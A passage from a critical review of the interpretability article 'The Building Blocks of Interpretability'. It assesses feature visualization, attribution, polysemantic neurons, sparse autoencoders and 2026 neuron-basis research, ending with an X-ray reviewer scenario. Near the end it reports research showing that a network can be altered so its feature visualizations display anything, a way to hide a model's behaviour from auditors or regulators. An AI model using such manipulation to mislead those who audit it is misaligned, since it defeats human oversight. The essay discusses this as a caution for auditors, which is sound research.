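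Those participants saw more pictures per channel than the article's readers do, since a semantic dictionary shows only one. In a second experiment, with 23 people, Borowski and colleagues included a condition with a single reference image. Accuracy fell to 65% with a feature visualization and 73% with a photograph. Even these figures may overstate how much the pictures help, because the two photographs in each question came from opposite extremes of the channel's range, and most photographs a doctor or reviewer looks at will fall in between.

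Some of the experimental results also favor the article. People who knew about image networks did no better than people who didn't, so reading the pictures may not require much training. Channels that looked especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than channels picked at random, so the published examples were probably not misleadingly good in this respect.

Olah and his co-authors used synthetic images mainly to avoid spurious correlations, such as the leash that accompanies the dog in so many photographs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this advantage directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel in GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one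 copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy still activated the channel more. Someone who knows that the channel responds to the dog and not to the leash should get this right.

The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed 50 for each type of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | about 67% |
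| Photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with visualizations | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

People with no reference images probably beat 50% by assuming that the main object in the photograph mattered. Feature visualizations raised accuracy only about seven percentage points above theirs, and photographs helped about as much. The two lead researchers also did about equally well with every kind of image when they took the test.

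So the synthetic pictures are informative, but they don't seem to have the advantage that Olah and his co-authors chose them for. This is less of a problem for the semantic dictionary than it might seem because, as they noted, one could build it with other methods. A dictionary illustrated with photographs would be easier to make and, on this evidence, easier to read.

### What a maximum leaves out

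Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined in *Don't trust your eyes* whether GoogLeNet processes synthetic pictures in the same way as photographs. They generated a picture for each class, such as "cat", and compared its activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same class. A score of 1 means that a synthetic cat picture resembles a cat photograph as closely as another cat photograph does, and 0 means that it resembles one no more than a photograph from a different class does. The scores were roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

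Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because they tested pictures of whole classes, while the article's dictionary uses pictures of hidden channels. Also, the people who predicted activations correctly 82% of the time had learned something about photographs from synthetic pictures. But the result is a good reason to be careful with displays that trace a label back through many layers, because the pictures for the layers in between may not show what a photograph would activate in them.

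Feature visualization is also limited mathematically, because it finds the input that maximizes a function, and a maximum reveals very little about the rest of the function. Suppose two channels both reach their highest activation, 10, on the same picture of a floppy ear, and their lowest, 0, on the same blank picture. On a photograph of a blanket, one outputs 1 and the other outputs 9. Their visualizations would still be identical, so nobody could use them to tell the channels apart.

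Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ be a channel's highest and lowest activations. Somebody who always guesses the midpoint between them will never be wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

For neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two extreme pictures can guarantee a smaller error than that, or even a correct answer about whether a photograph's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same is true for much simpler classes of functions, such as convex functions. Full guarantees are possible only for functions that are almost trivial, such as a straight line in one variable.

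This worst-case result doesn't show that channels in trained networks typically behave like the two in the example, and the experiments with people suggest that many don't. But anyone who relies on a feature visualization also needs evidence from another source about how the channel behaves below its maximum.

### Dividing credit between inputs

By 2018, research already suggested that many attribution methods were unreliable, and Olah and his co-authors considered whether the idea of attribution itself might be flawed. Attribution assumes that credit for an output can be divided among the inputs, which is difficult when the inputs interact.

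Suppose that a later neuron responds only when the network detects both a floppy ear, $x$, and a snout, $y$, so that its output is

$$f(x, y) = xy$$

The output is $f(0,0) = 0$ with neither the ear nor the snout present, and $f(1,1) = 1$ with both. Adding either one alone leaves the output at 0, so whichever is added second gets all the credit for the increase. Attribution is path-dependent when the credit varies in this way with the route from the starting point to the input.

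In general, the credits along a path $\gamma$ are

$$C_x = \int_\gamma \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,dx, \qquad C_y = \int_\gamma \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,dy$$

They always add up to the total change in the output, whatever the path, but the path determines how they share it. The article's rule doesn't follow a path at all. It multiplies each input by the gradient at the end point, where both derivatives of $xy$ equal 1:

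| Method | Credit for the ear | Credit for the snout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ear first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add the snout first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add both together at the same rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row is correct for each feature taken separately, since removing either the ear or the snout alone would lower the output by 1. But the sum of the two figures isn't meaningful, because the whole output was only 1. With ten features multiplied together, the sum would be 10. This matters for the article because its displays add up contributions across positions or channels, so a group of detectors that only matter in combination could look much more important than it is.

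Olah and his co-authors suggested that an interface could show users how path-dependent an attribution is, but argued that path dependence was not a serious problem for their own displays. They wrote that the relationship between adjacent layers is simple and essentially linear, so path dependence is "clearly" not a concern there. For layers further apart, attribution from high-level features to the output was, in their experience, much more consistent than attribution from pixels.

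The reply about adjacent layers is mostly right, but "clearly" isn't. Take a neuron in which both weights are 1 and the added constant is −1:

$$f(x, y) = \max(0,\; x + y - 1)$$

This neuron also responds only when both features are present, and it matches all four rows of the table, so a single layer is enough to produce the problem. The problem is easier to deal with here because the sum inside the brackets is linear. The ear contributes 1, the snout 1 and the constant −1, for a total of 1. A display that included the constant would be accurate, but one that showed only the two detectors would suggest that either could have activated the neuron alone.

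The argument about distant layers is weaker. The article bases it on experience without giving measurements, and methods can agree with each other and still be wrong. The article also relies on this argument more, because its opening interface runs from mixed4d to the class scores, with several layers in between.

### Random weights and impossible guarantees

Later in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues, including Justin Gilmer, the article's acting editor, published a simple check for saliency maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and looked at whether the maps changed. A network with random weights has learned nothing about dogs, so if its map still neatly outlines a dog, the map must largely be tracing edges in the photograph. Geirhos and colleagues recount that many existing methods failed checks of this kind. Maps made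 from plain gradients passed, but some popular methods that gave crisper pictures did not.

The checks are easy to run, but passing them proves little, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still describe the network badly. Their main lesson for interfaces is that a map may look right to people because it highlights what they see in the image, such as a dog, whether or not the network relied on it.

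There are also limits on what attribution can guarantee. Compare the product $xy$ with the average of the same two inputs:

$$f(x,y) = xy, \qquad g(x,y) = \frac{x + y}{2}$$

Both $f$ and $g$ rise from 0 to 1 as the ear and snout appear, and adding the two features at the same rate gives each a credit of 0.5 in both cases. But if the ear is covered, $f$ falls to 0 and $g$ falls only to 0.5. A user could not tell from the credits which drop to expect.

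Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this difficulty is general. Their theorem covers methods whose credits always add up to the change in the output, and whose credits for the sum of two models equal the sum of the credits for each. When models can be as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions about how the output would respond to a change in an input. The theorem doesn't cover the article's rule, because the rule's credits needn't add up to the change in the output, but that is no reason to trust it more. As with feature visualization, this result rules out a guarantee that attribution works but doesn't show that it usually fails. A user who wants to know what would happen without the ear can often cover the ear and run the network again.

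### Polysemantic neurons and learned features

Polysemantic neurons are a particular problem for a semantic dictionary, which gives every neuron one picture. If a neuron responded to both cats and cars but its picture showed only a cat, a reader looking at a street scene would mistake its response to the cars for strong evidence of a cat.

Olah and his co-authors suggested two remedies. An interface could show several different pictures for each neuron, or it could "rotate" the dictionary so that its entries stood for combinations of neurons that were easier to understand than the neurons themselves. The groups from matrix factorization are combinations of this kind, but neat-looking groups may not be the right ones. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built a bank of 28 artificial edge detectors with known differences in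 frequency, angle and phase. Non-negative matrix factorization, the method in the article, recovered none of these three dimensions, while independent component analysis recovered them all. Dey and colleagues were looking for patterns across a whole dataset, whereas the article groups neurons for one photograph at a time, so their result is a reason for caution about the article's groups but doesn't show that they are wrong.

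In the following years, most researchers came to explain polysemantic neurons by superposition. A layer with 528 channels can have at most 528 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If a network stores each concept as a direction, it can fit many more concepts than it has neurons, though the concepts interfere with each other somewhat. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, so looking at neurons one by one is the wrong approach.

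This led researchers to sparse autoencoders, the tool that some of the auditing agents had. Each feature $i$ in its list is a direction $v_i$, and training fits the features to a layer's activations $a$:

$$\min \; \Big\| a - \sum_i c_i v_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |c_i|$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate descriptions and the second penalizes long ones, where $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. In effect, this is the rotated dictionary that the article suggested, with many more entries than neurons. The features are often easier to name than neurons, but the reader has to trust a second model as well as the display. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, the usual summary scores were often not enough to tell whether the features reflected anything the network had learned.

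### The return to neurons in 2026

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for GoogLeNet, an explanation he had helped to establish. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They supposed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. When Cammarata re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

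He came to a similar view of the neuron that responds to cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a report on newsroomamerica.com, he now thinks it responds to a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share. If he is right, the neuron that the article used as an example of one without a clean meaning does have one.

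GoogLeNet's last hidden layer was the hardest to interpret, with almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames its architecture and the weak tools of the time. He trained a version with ordinary architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This result is also relevant to the hope expressed in the article of finding principles for designing interpretable models, since the improvements were meant to help deep networks learn and unintentionally made them easier to interpret.

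Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

Some of this difference comes from better tools and newer models, and some from a broader definition of a single function. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who watched the neuron develop during training can see the connection, but someone who sees only the inputs that activate the finished neuron most strongly might well call them unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the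 chosen thresholds, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

It is better to test whether a description predicts what a neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The researchers still found that some neurons are polysemantic.

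Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic, November 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't include the name. The dictionary in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also describes neurons by what activates them, so it could miss what a neuron's different uses have in common.

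Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that a language model's computations can be described about as compactly with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. But a compact description can still be very long. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model while raising its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. An auditor of a large model may therefore find its neurons clearer but have many more of them to read.

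Other researchers objected that the claim was too strong. Chris Potts of Stanford University said Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models.

Hilton's point and the new findings are compatible, since a person can know what many parts of a machine do without knowing much about how they work together. The reassessment makes the article's focus on neurons look better than it did for several years. But it is evidence that neurons have meanings, and much weaker evidence about whether a display conveys them. If a display represents a neuron with a picture of a cat, a reader will misread the neuron's response to a car, whether the neuron is polysemantic or detects V shapes.

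Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also report that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of decomposing whole models towards present-day safety work.

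### The same misleading picture for a doctor and a reviewer

Suppose the pneumonia classifier's marker channel responds to bright, straight edges. The metal marker activates it, but a row of ribs activates it more, so the channel's feature visualization looks like ribs. The explanation for every X-ray with a marker then shows "ribs" raising the pneumonia score.

A doctor who believes this may rely on an output that deserves less confidence, which could harm a patient. But the doctor can look at the lungs on the X-ray, order another test and see how the patient responds to treatment. The doctor also makes a new decision for each patient, and might start to ignore the display after a few cases in which ribs seemed to matter strangely often.

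A reviewer who believes the same picture concludes that the classifier relies on the patient's anatomy, and approves it. If the hospital takes 200 X-rays with a marker every week and the marker causes a wrong output in 5% of them, this misreading leads to about 500 wrong outputs a year. The reviewer may never hear of them. Examining more X-rays before the decision might not have helped, because a feature visualization is the same for every image and would have been misleading each time. A second reviewer with the same display would probably have made the same mistake.

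The reviewer is also less likely to notice a mistake when a display makes a faulty classifier look reliable, because the reviewer then stops investigating. If the display makes a reliable classifier look faulty, the reviewer will probably investigate further and may discover the misunderstanding.

Somebody may also want to mislead the reviewer. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a person with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations show almost anything, including the Mona Lisa, while it still classifies photographs nearly as well. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The researchers don't know whether this will become a realistic threat, but they imagine a startup using it to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator. They conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable tool for auditors who did not train the model. Training a model against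 what an interface shows could also create a mismatch between the display and the model's behaviour, even if nobody intended it.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion about it, and always combining them with other evidence such as photographs from the dataset. The reviewer could easily follow this advice, and would see that many of the X-rays that activate the "rib" channel have a small piece of metal in the corner.
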